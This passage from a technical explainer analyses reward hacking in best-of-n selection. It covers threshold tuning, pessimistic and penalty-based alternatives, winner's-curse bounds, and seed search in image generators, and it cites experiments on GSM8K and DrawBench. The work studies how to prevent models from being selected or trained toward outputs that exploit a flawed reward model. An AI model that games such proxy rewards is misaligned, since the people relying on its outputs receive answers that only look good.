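If the top 5% of scores are faulty, the best number of draws, n, is 4. If only the top 1% are faulty, it is 9 or 10, and for the top 0.1% it is 31. The best n is roughly $1/\sqrt p$, where p is the fraction of scores that are faulty, because the gain from another draw shrinks like $1/n^2$ while the loss stays close to $p$. Making a fault a hundred times rarer therefore allows only about ten times as many draws. With a 5% fault, average true reward falls from 0.62 at n = 4 to 0.07 at n = 50.

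*HedgeTune*, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, estimates the threshold from data. The engineer collects outputs that have both a proxy score and a true score, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and solves the equation above numerically. The method needs no further access to the generator, but it needs true scores, which best-of-n lacks. Khalaf and colleagues suggest obtaining them once, from a stronger language model acting as judge or from a reward model too expensive for everyday use.

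The true scores matter most at the top of the ranking. Best-of-100 takes 63% of its winners from the top 1% of outputs, but a random sample of 1,000 labelled outputs contains only about ten of these. A sensible approach is to label a larger share of the high-scoring outputs and correct for the uneven sampling.

HedgeTune can also tune two alternatives to best-of-n. *Soft best-of-n* draws n candidates and selects one with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda\hat r}$. When $\lambda$ is zero, the choice is uniform, and as $\lambda$ grows, the method approaches best-of-n. Lowering $\lambda$ therefore weakens the selection without reducing n. At the best $\lambda$, the true reward and the proxy reward of the selected outputs have zero covariance.

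*Best-of-Poisson* runs best-of-n with the number of candidates set to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$. The winner's percentile $u$ has density $(\mu u+1)e^{\mu(u-1)}$, so no output becomes more than $\mu+1$ times as likely. Khalaf and colleagues designed the method to imitate the ideal result of training with a KL penalty, without any training. When the reward is the percentile itself, the two methods differ by at most 0.007 nats at equal average reward. Because the imitation is close, it has the same weakness as the ideal, and a large $\mu$ leads to reward hacking just as a large $n$ does in best-of-n.

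In their synthetic test, where they deliberately corrupted the top 5% of scores, soft best-of-n with a well-tuned $\lambda$ achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached roughly 50.

They also tested trained proxies, following the same plan as Gao, Schulman and Hilton. The gold model was AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. The proxies were small Pythia networks trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Each proxy scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Several runs had the familiar peak in gold score, and tuning either n or $\lambda$ reached it. In other runs, selecting by the proxy lowered the gold score from the start, so even ideal tuning could do no better than making no selection.

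### A guarantee in terms of squared error

HedgeTune needs the whole curve $r(u)$. Huang and colleagues instead derive worst-case guarantees from a single number, the reward model's mean squared error $\varepsilon^2_{\text{RM}}$ on ordinary answers. These guarantees hold for every reward model with that error.

They compare best-of-n with a target policy $\pi^*$ that gives good answers. How well the base policy *covers* those answers matters, because no selection method can return an answer that never appears. They measure this with

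$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

which is large if the target's typical answers are rare under the base policy. Once n is large enough relative to $C$, best-of-n's shortfall in average true reward is, up to constants, at most

$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}})}{n}+\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2_{\text{RM}}},$$

where rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. The first term shrinks as n grows, because more draws make it likelier that a good answer is among the candidates. The second grows because selection can multiply the mean squared error by as much as n. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ is 0.01, the second term reaches 1 at n = 10,000, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

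With the best n, the shortfall is of order $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^{2/3}$. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot do better than this in general, although the limit for any method is of order $\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2_{\text{RM}}}$. At $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}=0.01$ and $C=1$, ignoring constants and logarithms, these are about 0.046 and 0.01. Best-of-n falls short because n sets both how many answers the program examines and how heavily it relies on the scores, so a wider search always means heavier reliance on them.

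Their alternative, *InferenceTimePessimism*, gives each job its own parameter. It aims to draw an answer with probability

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\left\{0,\frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\}.$$

Here $\beta$ sets the degree of caution and $\lambda$ is a cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers that score below the cut-off get zero weight. Above it, the weight grows linearly with the score, whereas in the ideal result of KL-penalised training it grows exponentially. The program first estimates $\lambda$ from n sampled answers. It then considers candidates one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

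For a fixed $\beta$, the largest possible weight does not depend on n, so drawing more samples improves the search without making the method rely more on extreme scores. With the right $\beta$, the method achieves the best possible rate. Its guarantee does not get worse as n grows, but its actual performance still can if it starts above the guaranteed level.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with Phi-3-Mini as the generator. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over the base policy.

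| Reward model | Best-of-n, n = 8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.61 ± 1.13 | 0.87 ± 0.94 |
| GEMMA-RM, 2 billion | 4.10 ± 1.08 | 5.61 ± 0.92 |
| LLAMA-RM, 3 billion | 12.12 ± 0.95 | 12.03 ± 0.90 |
| ARMO-RM, 7 billion | 13.12 ± 0.96 | 12.44 ± 0.88 |

Pessimism prevented the damage from the weakest reward model, but it made no clear difference with the two strongest. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers chose the best $\beta$ but kept n fixed at 8,192. With OASST, best-of-n improved on the base policy at first and fell below it as n grew, so a smaller n would have given a better result.

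### A guarantee in terms of comparisons

Sriraman and Block reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-n. They measure the reward model's error, $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, by how often it misorders two ordinary answers, and success by *win rate*, the probability that the selected answer is truly better than a fresh answer from the base policy, with ties counting as half.

Their measure of coverage is also different. For a number $M$, they use

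$$\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\max\{0,\;\pi^*(y)-M\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\},$$

where the sum runs over all possible answers. This is the part of the target policy's probability that exceeds $M$ times the base policy's. It is zero if the target never makes an answer more than $M$ times as likely.

They prove that best-of-n's shortfall in win rate is, up to constants, at most

$$n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})+\mathcal{E}_{n/\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

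Again, one term rises with n and the other falls. For any selection method, there are provably cases in which the shortfall is at least of order $\min_M\{M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}+\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\}$. With the right n, best-of-n matches this limit up to a logarithmic factor, so no other selection method can improve on it by much in the worst case.

Drawing too many samples still makes the result worse, and Sriraman and Block propose a simple variant of best-of-N to prevent this. It draws N candidates, ranks them by proxy reward, and returns one of the top N/M at random. With N = 1,000 and M = 10, it picks at random from the best 100. As N grows with M fixed at 10, the result approaches a random draw from the top tenth of the base policy's outputs, ranked by proxy reward. Rewind-and-repeat, which returns the first output whose reward reaches a threshold, has the same distribution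 as this limit when a fraction 1/M of outputs reach the threshold.

The shortfall of this variant is at most of order $\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}+1/N$. Only the last term depends on N, and it shrinks as N grows. The exploit with a base probability of 0.001 outscores everything else, so best-of-1,000 returns it 63% of the time, while the variant with M = 10 returns it only about 1% of the time.

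Whether that protection is worth having depends on how the errors are distributed. With the Student's t error from the first table, the top tenth of outputs has an average quality of about 0.92, while best-of-1,000 averages only 0.35 and best-of-n doesn't exceed 0.9 at any n. With the standard normal error, the top tenth averages 1.24 and best-of-1,000 averages 2.29, so the same protection gives up nearly half of the available gain.

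### Why both verdicts can be right

In both analyses, a large n can cause reward hacking and n needs tuning, but the analyses define loss differently. Suppose nearly all answers have a true reward between 0.50 and 0.51, and one in a thousand has a true reward of 1. A method that always returns the best of the nearly identical answers has a win rate of about 99.9% against the base policy, but its average reward is 0.51 when 1 was possible.

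Huang and colleagues' proof that best-of-n is suboptimal depends on cases like this, in which a rare set of answers has a large effect on average reward. Sriraman and Block point out that such answers hardly affect the win rate. They also show that, by win rate, the idealised policy behind InferenceTimePessimism can be worse than their own by an arbitrarily large factor. Each method is close to optimal by the standard its designers chose, and neither proof applies to the other standard.

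The assumptions about the reward model differ too. Since $\varepsilon^2_{\text{RM}}$ depends on the scale of the scores and $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ does not, a reward model can be good by one measure and bad by the other.

If answers are either right or wrong, the disagreement disappears, because win rate and average reward carry the same information. The ideal policy gives only the base policy's correct answers and makes each more likely by the same factor. If a fifth of the base policy's answers are correct, that factor is 5. Huang and colleagues' theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal when the factor is uniform, which may be why the GSM8K results are so close for the better reward models. Results on mathematics problems with a checkable final answer therefore cannot show which analysis is the better guide for essays or conversation.

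Win rate seems the more meaningful target for chat, where people supply only comparisons, but it doesn't measure how bad a loss is. If best-of-100 returns an exploit 9.5% of the time, the exploit can lower the win rate by at most 9.5 percentage points, whether it is a clumsy sentence or a dangerous dose of medicine. Average true reward reflects the difference if someone can put a number on the harm. With either target, the right $\beta$ or M depends on how wrong the reward model is, which an engineer can't determine from proxy scores alone.

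## What bandit theory says about trusting the highest estimate

Bandit algorithms also act on uncertain estimates, and good ones lose little reward even though they start with no knowledge of the arms. They can do this because each choice, or *pull*, gives new information about the chosen arm. Whether best-of-n can use similar methods depends on what we treat as an arm and what we would learn by pulling it again.

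| Arm | One pull | Errors that averaging removes | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finished output | Score it again | None | All of its error |
| A noise seed reused across prompts | Generate and score a picture for a new prompt | Those specific to one prompt | Overrating of whatever the seed's pictures have in common |
| A model, or a wording of the prompt | Draw and score a fresh output | Those specific to one output | Average overrating of that arm's outputs |

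The first row describes ordinary best-of-n, where scoring a sample again gives the same score, as with the Sydney answer. Some scorers, such as a chatbot that samples its verdict, vary between runs. Averaging several verdicts reduces this variation, but not the error they share.

For the second row, suppose a reward model overrates saturated colour and some seeds tend to give saturated pictures whatever the prompt. Each seed's error then has a part that is constant across prompts, with standard deviation $\tau$ across seeds, and a part that varies by prompt, with standard deviation $\nu$. After m prompts, the average error has standard deviation $\sqrt{\tau^2+\nu^2/m}$. If $\tau$ is 0.5 and $\nu$ is 1, this is 1.12 after one prompt and 0.51 after a hundred, and it never falls below 0.5. If the reward model overrated every seed's pictures equally, the error would not affect the comparison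 between seeds.

*A Bandit Framework for Optimal Selection of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Merentitis, Vollgraf and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of the third row. The arms were game-playing programs with different designs, and each pull let one program play for a while. The score combined the game's true reward with a measure of how well the program could predict its environment. The prediction measure gave a smoother and earlier signal, but the researchers kept the true reward because they needed it to tell good programs apart. One bandit algorithm, UCB1, picked the best program in all 200 runs of two simple environments.

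An arm can also be a recurring way of solving a problem. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses such arms to model training with an unreliable checker. In its simplest model, if the checker accepts correct solutions at a higher rate than incorrect ones, its errors slow training but don't change where it ends. If the checker accepts incorrect solutions at a higher rate, they take over during training. Experiments on Python problems with artificial checker errors showed the same boundary.

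That model gives every incorrect solution the same chance of acceptance, so it leaves out exploits. Suppose the checker accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones, except for one kind of incorrect solution that it always accepts. More pulls will only make it more certain that this kind has the highest average score.

### The winner's curse

The name "winner's curse" comes from the oil industry. Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell of the oil company Arco published the idea in 1971. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, Arco had won every lease it bid on in one sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years. The three men had to prevent a repeat. Each bidder for a lease estimates the value of the oil under it. Even if these estimates are right on average, the highest bidder tends to be a company that has overestimated. *On Competitive Bidding*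 later confirmed the argument in a more general mathematical model. Thaler (1988) suggests auctioning a jar of coins to a class. The average bid will probably be below the value of the coins and the winning bid above it.

A decision-maker with no rivals can have the same problem. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers three alternatives that are all worth zero. If the estimates have independent standard normal errors, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The curse is weaker when the true values are further apart, because errors then decide the choice less often. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their published figures for this effect, but the pattern remained. For two alternatives with true values $\Delta$ apart, the expected disappointment is $0.56\,e^{-\Delta^2/4}$, which is 0.21 for a difference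 of 2 and 0.01 for a difference of 4.

There is a general limit on the size of the curse. Let $X_i$ be the reward model's error on candidate $i$, and suppose that it has mean zero and is *sub-Gaussian* with scale $\sigma$, which means that $\mathbb{E}[e^{aX_i}]\le e^{a^2\sigma^2/2}$ for every number $a$. A normal error with standard deviation $\sigma$ meets this condition exactly. The winner's error is at most the largest error among the candidates, and for any $a>0$,

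$$e^{a\,\mathbb{E}[\max_i X_i]}\le\mathbb{E}\big[e^{a\max_i X_i}\big]\le\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\big[e^{aX_i}\big]\le n\,e^{a^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms and choosing the best $a$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[X_{\text{winner}}]\le\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}.$$

The proof doesn't require the candidates to be independent. With $\sigma=1$ the limit is 3.03 for n = 100 and 4.29 for n = 10,000, so a hundredfold increase in draws raises it by less than half. The Student's t error from the previous section is not sub-Gaussian, and no such limit applies to it.

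The limit is often too pessimistic because quality also affects which candidate wins. In the earlier example with standard normal quality and error, the winner of best-of-100 has an average error of 1.77. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, give a limit that takes this into account:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[X_T]\big|\le\sigma\sqrt{2\,I(T;X_1,\dots,X_n)}.$$

Here $T$ is the index of the selected candidate, and $I$ is the *mutual information*, which measures in nats how much knowing the errors reduces uncertainty about $T$. It is zero if the program picks at random, and at most $\log n$, which gives the earlier limit again. Russo and Zou extend the result to errors with different variances and to errors with somewhat heavier tails.

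Suppose there are two candidates with standard normal quality and error. Knowing both errors would let someone guess the winner only imperfectly, and the mutual information between the errors and the choice is $\log 2-\tfrac12$, or 0.19 nats. The limit is therefore 0.62, compared with 1.18 from the general formula and a true value of 0.40. Adding randomness to the choice, as soft best-of-n does, lowers both the mutual information and the limit, but it also makes the choice depend less on quality.

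### Correcting the estimate without changing the choice

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that moves each estimate towards the value expected before seeing it, and moves less reliable estimates further. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a similar 2007 article, notes that both that article and Smith and Winkler's use hierarchical Bayesian models, which learn from the whole set of alternatives how far to move each estimate.

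If quality is standard normal and the error is normal with standard deviation $s$, an output with score $U$ has an expected quality of $U/(1+s^2)$. In the best-of-100 example, using this formula lowers the winner's average score from 3.55 to 1.77, which equals its average quality and removes the average disappointment.

But dividing every score by the same number does not change their order, so best-of-n still returns the same output. The correction changes the choice only if some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose one answer scores 3 with an error standard deviation of 0.5, and another scores 4 with one of 1.73. Their expected qualities are 2.4 and 1, so the first is the better choice. An ordinary reward model returns only the score, so an estimate of its reliability has to come from another source.

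### Optimism needs true rewards

Many bandit algorithms favour uncertain arms. UCB1, short for "upper confidence bound", gives each arm an index

$$\bar r_a+\sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{N_a}},$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the arm's average reward so far, $N_a$ is the number of times the algorithm has pulled it, and $t$ is the total number of pulls. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. At each step, the algorithm pulls the arm with the highest index. An arm can have a high index because it has done well or because it has had few pulls.

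Further pulls correct this optimism if each one returns a true reward. The algorithm keeps pulling an overrated arm, so the arm's average falls towards its real value and its bonus shrinks, until another arm has a higher index. The number of pulls of an inferior arm grows only logarithmically with the total number of pulls.

If the algorithm instead observes a frozen proxy reward, the same reasoning leads to the wrong arm. The plain answers naming Canberra have a true reward of 2.2, and the courteous answers naming Sydney have a true reward of −1.4. With the scores rescaled to between 0 and 1, UCB1 correctly estimates that the Sydney answers have the higher proxy reward, so it tries Canberra less and less often. Its guarantee still holds for the proxy reward, but it loses 3.6 points of true reward in almost every round.

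The bonus makes the problem worse because it directs the search towards unfamiliar outputs, for which the reward model probably had the least training data. Trying such an output is an efficient way to learn about it if the rewards are true. But if they come from a frozen proxy, the search is likely to find exploits, and no later observation exposes them. Random exploration, such as the epsilon-greedy searches over noise seeds in the next section, cannot expose them either.

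Checking the true quality of a few candidates can make a large difference. Suppose exploits fill the top 1% of scores and the reward model ranks everything else well. Best-of-100 then returns an exploit 63% of the time. If a person checks the candidates from the highest score downwards and stops at the first sound one, they need two checks on average, because the average batch of 100 contains one exploit.

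### What pessimism guarantees

Without true observations, bandit theory recommends the opposite attitude. Suppose we know a margin $w(a)$ for every candidate that is at least as large as the reward model's error on it. The lower estimate $L(a)=\hat r(a)-w(a)$ then never exceeds the true reward. If $a^*$ is the best candidate and $\hat a$ is the one with the highest lower estimate, then

$$r^*(a^*)-r^*(\hat a)\le r^*(a^*)-L(\hat a)\le r^*(a^*)-L(a^*)\le 2w(a^*).$$

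The loss depends only on how uncertain we are about the *best* candidate. If we instead choose the candidate with the highest score, the limit on the loss is $w(a^*)+w(\hat a)$, and the second term can be very large because this rule tends to pick overrated candidates.

In the four-candidate example, suppose the margin is 4.5 for the Sydney answer and 0.5 for the other three. The Sydney answer's lower estimate is −1.9, while the plain Canberra answer's is 1.5, the highest of the four. Pessimism leads to the right answer here, but only because the suspect candidate has the largest margin. Huang and colleagues' method, InferenceTimePessimism, needs no such margins because it relies less on high scores in general, but it doesn't distinguish suspect high scores from sound ones.

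### Answers that few people have compared

In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) derive uncertainty from the number of comparisons behind each score. They replace the neural reward model with a table of scores for K arms, each a possible answer to the same prompt. Annotators compare pairs of arms, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

In their main example, arm 1 has a true reward of 1, and arms 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons between arms 1 and 2 but only one between arms 1 and 3. Arm 1 wins about 731 of the 1,000, so the estimated difference between arms 1 and 2 is close to the true value of 1. Arm 3 has a 27% chance of winning its single comparison. If it does, the usual training loss keeps falling as arm 3's score rises relative to arm 1's, so fitting the data completely makes the difference infinite. Best-of-n would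 then return arm 3 whenever both were among the candidates.

With probability 73%, arm 1 wins that comparison, and the fitted score of arm 3 goes to minus infinity. That score is just as inaccurate, but it does no harm because arm 3 is not selected. The fit gives rarely compared arms extreme scores in both directions and does not overrate them on average, but selection favors the ones whose scores are too high. If ten inferior arms were each compared once with arm 1, at least one would beat it with probability 96%.

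Zhu and colleagues prove that for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, some three-armed bandit problem has at least a 9% chance of this outcome. This risk disappears as the number of comparisons grows if each pair's share of them stays fixed, because even the rare pairs then have plenty of data.

The analysis also gives a reason for training reward models for only one pass, as is common. If all scores start equal, a single gradient step changes each arm's score in proportion to its wins minus its losses. That difference is +1 for arm 3 if it wins its only comparison and about +461 for arm 1, so arm 1 scores higher. The scores are crude after one step, but a rarely compared arm cannot get a high one.

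The standard pessimistic remedy subtracts a penalty from each arm's estimated score, and the penalty is larger for arms with fewer comparisons. It comes with a guarantee if the scores have a fixed range and the best arm appears often enough in the data. Without a fixed range, a finite penalty cannot offset an infinite score. Confidence intervals are also hard to compute for a neural network.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* instead changes the labels during training. The label $y$ for a comparison starts at 1 if the first arm won and 0 if it lost. After each pass, the algorithm moves it towards the reward model's current prediction:

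$$y\leftarrow(1-\beta)\,y+\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(a)-\hat r(a')\big).$$

When a pair has many comparisons, the scores change much faster than the labels, so they fit the data before the labels have moved far. The labels of a rarely compared pair change first, so if arm 3 won its only comparison, that label falls from 1 towards about one half before it has much effect on the score. The step sizes and stopping time matter because a pair with mixed results settles at no preference if training continues indefinitely.

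In a simulation with 60 comparisons and 10 or 20 arms, the new method found the best arm, while both ordinary fitting and the pessimistic penalty led to reward hacking. The simulation used only one random seed. The researchers suggest that the penalty failed because the scores were unbounded. They also trained reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters on labels from a 6-billion-parameter model, which served as the true reward. When they trained a small language model against these reward models, true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps with ordinary fitting but kept rising with the new method.

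The theory covers only errors caused by scarce data. If annotators consistently favour long answers, a thousand comparisons will make the reward model confident in the wrong preference. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of bias may also contribute to reward hacking.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

A neural reward model scores answers that no annotator has ever seen, so counting comparisons is not enough. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate unfamiliarity from a second network's mistakes. Their method has three steps:

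1. Sample ordinary answers from the generator and record the internal activations they produce after the first ten layers of the frozen reward model.
2. Train a smaller network, the predictor, to reproduce those activations from the prompt and answer.
3. Measure the predictor's squared error $\alpha(x,y)$ on each new candidate, and select the candidate with the highest $\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\alpha(x,y)$.

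The predictor should be accurate on the kinds of answer it trained on and inaccurate on others. The idea comes from "curiosity" methods in reinforcement learning, which give a program a bonus for the same kind of error so that it explores new situations. Yu and colleagues turn the bonus into a penalty because best-of-n cannot learn from what it explores. The penalty needs no human labels, and computing it takes about as much work as computing the score.

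They tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator, a small reward model trained on the OASST dataset, and up to n = 512 candidates per problem. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best n, followed by the percentage at n = 512.

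| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 81.3, 80.3 | 82.6, 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, 8.5 | 13.6, 11.9 | 12.3, 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, 1.7 | 22.9, 22.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the combined method gains 9.6 percentage points at n = 512. The paper's 15.5% improvement is a relative figure that compares the new method at its best n with the reward model at n = 512. The paper also describes accuracy as rising steadily with n, but accuracy falls from 82.6% to 81.1%. The penalty still prevents most of the decline.

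The middle column shows a more surprising result. The penalty alone beats the reward model on all three tests, even though it ignores the reward model's score and picks the answer that looks most familiar. On the two harder tests, adding the score to the penalty makes the result worse. This suggests that the score was a very poor predictor of correctness at large n, and that how typical an answer looked was a fairly good one.

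Formatting is part of the explanation. The GSM8K prompt asks for the final number in a set form at the end. For one problem about laundry, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long and wrong and lacked this ending, and the penalty moved it to 996th. For another, a short, correct answer in the required form ranked 976th under the reward model, and the penalty moved it to first. Yu and colleagues say that the penalty filters out wrongly formatted answers. The penalty may help less with essays or conversation, where good answers come in many forms.

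The design of the predictor matters too. When it learned to reproduce the activations of a randomly initialised network, accuracy at n = 512 reached at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's activations in the same experiment. A more powerful predictor also did slightly worse than a simple one, although its training error was about half as large. Yu and colleagues think it had become too good at reproducing the activations for unfamiliar answers, so its errors no longer distinguished them from familiar ones.

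The method provably beats best-of-n in a simplified setting, where answers are normally distributed vectors and the true reward is a weighted sum of a few of their features. The reward model weighs those features perfectly. All its error comes from other features, which never vary in the predictor's training data, so the size of the penalty shows how large the error could be. Suppose quality and error are standard normal and the penalty equals the size of the error. The average quality of the selected answer is then within 0.80 of the best candidate's, for any n. At n = 1,000, this guarantees an average quality of at least 2.44, compared with 2.29 for best-of-n.

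But in this setting best-of-n also keeps improving as n grows, so the theorem does not explain the decline in the experiments. The assumption about the training data is also doubtful. In the experiments, the predictor learns from up to 5,000 answers by the same generator that later supplies the candidates. An exploit with a base probability of 1% would appear about 50 times in 5,000 answers, and the predictor could learn to treat it as familiar. An exploit with a base probability of one in 100,000 would probably not appear at all, so the penalty is more likely to catch it, though an unusual but excellent answer would receive the same penalty.

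## Choosing noise seeds for image generators

A deterministic sampler turns each noise seed into one picture, so keeping the highest-scoring of n independent random seeds is exactly best-of-n. The amplification factor, the KL formula and the hacking threshold apply unchanged. Ma and colleagues depart from this in one way in their experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. To save computation, they score pictures made with 50 network evaluations and then rerun the winning seed with 250, so the final picture can differ slightly from the one they scored.

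### Searches that learn from earlier scores

Random search uses the scores only after it has drawn every candidate. Ma and colleagues also test three methods that use the scores during the search.

*Zero-order search* starts from one random seed and creates a few variants by making small random changes to it. The program generates a finished picture from each variant, moves to the variant with the highest score and repeats from there. The search needs only scores, not gradients.

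*Search over paths* works on unfinished pictures. The program partly denoises several seeds, adds different noise to copies of each one, and then removes slightly more noise than it added. Reward models are designed to score clean pictures, so the program scores the generator's current guess at the finished image. It keeps the few highest-scoring copies and repeats the process until no noise remains.

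*Gradient search* calculates how the score would change with each number in the seed, then moves the seed in the direction that raises the score. This takes a lot of memory because the calculation runs backwards through the reward model and every step of the sampler. On ImageNet, gradient search had no significant advantage over zero-order search when both used roughly the same amount of compute.

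In all three, later candidates depend on earlier scores, so the search can amplify an exploit by more than a factor of n, as the next section explains.

### Sharper pictures, less variety

The ImageNet experiments use SiT-XL, a generator that makes a picture for a given class, such as "goldfish". Ma and colleagues evaluate sets of 50,000 pictures with the Inception Score and FID. The Inception Score is high when a standard classifier assigns each picture to a class with high probability and the pictures cover many classes. FID compares the statistics of the generated pictures with those of real ones. A lower FID is better, and it rises if the generated pictures are too alike.

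The researchers first chose seeds using the evaluation measures themselves, and both measures improved substantially. This showed that better seeds exist, but engineers can rarely use the final evaluation measures when choosing seeds. The researchers then tried two more realistic reward models: CLIP, which matches pictures to text, and DINO, a vision network with a classifier attached. For each picture, they drew up to 256 seeds and kept the one that CLIP or DINO scored highest for the intended class.

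The Inception Score kept rising as the number of seeds grew, but beyond a certain number FID got worse. Changes in precision and recall help explain why. Precision (the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones) rose, while recall (the share of the real pictures' variety that the generated ones cover) fell. Ma and colleagues call this failure verifier hacking.

The selected pictures can lose variety even if every one of them is good. Best-of-256 takes 63% of its winners from the top 0.4% of scores. If a classifier is most confident about goldfish seen from the side, nearly all the selected goldfish will be seen from the side. In earlier sections, each output had its own true reward, but variety is a property of the whole set, so even a reward model that ranked single pictures perfectly could reduce it. This may matter a great deal to someone generating a thousand goldfish pictures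 for a dataset, though not to someone who wants only one.

The evaluation is partly independent of the selection because the Inception Score and FID use a third network. But the Inception Score, much like the selection, depends on a classifier's confidence, so its rise is weaker evidence than the fall in recall.

### How each reward model's bias shows up

For text prompts, Ma and colleagues used FLUX.1-dev, a generator with 12 billion parameters, and the 200 prompts in the DrawBench test set. They drew 96 seeds per prompt and compared three reward models. The Aesthetic predictor rates visual appeal without using the prompt, CLIPScore measures how well the picture matches the prompt, and ImageReward predicts general human preference. They also built an *ensemble*, which ranks the candidates by each model and selects the one with the best average rank.

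Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, used as a separate judge, marked each picture out of 100 for accuracy to the prompt, originality, visual quality, consistency and emotional effect. The last column of the table gives the average mark.

| Seeds selected by | Aesthetic | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
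| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Selecting by either Aesthetic or CLIPScore lowers the other score by 2 to 3%. This is a mild form of hacking, because the losses are small and Gemini's score rises in every row. Ma and colleagues point out that each selected picture is still one that the generator would ordinarily produce.

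The ensemble improves each score less than the reward model dedicated to that score does, but it gets the highest mark from Gemini. Suppose a stylised picture that ignores the prompt ranks 1st by Aesthetic and 60th by each of the other two. Its average rank is about 40, so it loses to a picture that ranks 10th by all three. A picture that exploits one reward model therefore rarely wins unless the others also rate it highly.

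Gemini's scores should be treated with some caution, because Gemini is also a learned model and no people rated the images. Searching 64 seeds with the ensemble raised its scores for originality by 7.8 points and emotional effect by 5.4, but visual quality rose by only 0.6 and consistency did not rise. Even without search, Gemini scored a smaller generator, PixArt-Σ, slightly above FLUX, although CLIPScore and ImageReward are both higher for FLUX. Gemini's scores may simply be biased toward certain styles.

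On a second test set, T2I-CompBench, separate networks check whether the picture has the requested colours, textures and positions. Selecting from 64 seeds by Aesthetic lowered the texture score from 0.63 to 0.58, while selecting by ImageReward raised it to 0.74 and by the ensemble to 0.72. ImageReward beat the ensemble in all six categories, and Ma and colleagues blame the Aesthetic model in the ensemble. Adding a reward model to an ensemble helps only if its scores reflect the quality the user wants.

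Selection also improved the scores of a version of the generator Stable Diffusion XL already trained on human preferences. The only scores reported for that experiment come from the ensemble's own members, so it provides no independent evidence of quality.

### Swapping the reward model

Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025) ran a similar comparison with 195 candidates per prompt in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*. Their generator, Infinity-2B, builds a picture in 13 stages from coarse to fine by randomly sampling discrete tokens instead of using diffusion, but best-of-n works the same way. The scores below come from the test set's checks, not from the reward models that selected the images.

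| Reward model | Colour | Texture | Spatial | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Aesthetic | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| CLIPScore | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| ImageReward | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Ensemble | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.62 |

ImageReward is the best choice for colour and texture, but it hardly improves the positions of objects, even with 195 pictures to choose from. LLaVA-OneVision, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, raises the spatial score by 0.10, so the generator was already producing pictures with correct layouts that ImageReward failed to select. LLaVA-OneVision takes 500 milliseconds per picture, compared with 25 for ImageReward.

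Riise and colleagues also varied the number of candidate images per prompt on DrawBench. With 54 candidates, selecting by Aesthetic raised that score from 6.06 to 6.92 and lowered CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.68. With 390, Aesthetic rose to 7.19 and CLIPScore fell to 0.67, so most of the drop in CLIPScore had occurred by 54 candidates.

### Do small steps prevent hacking?

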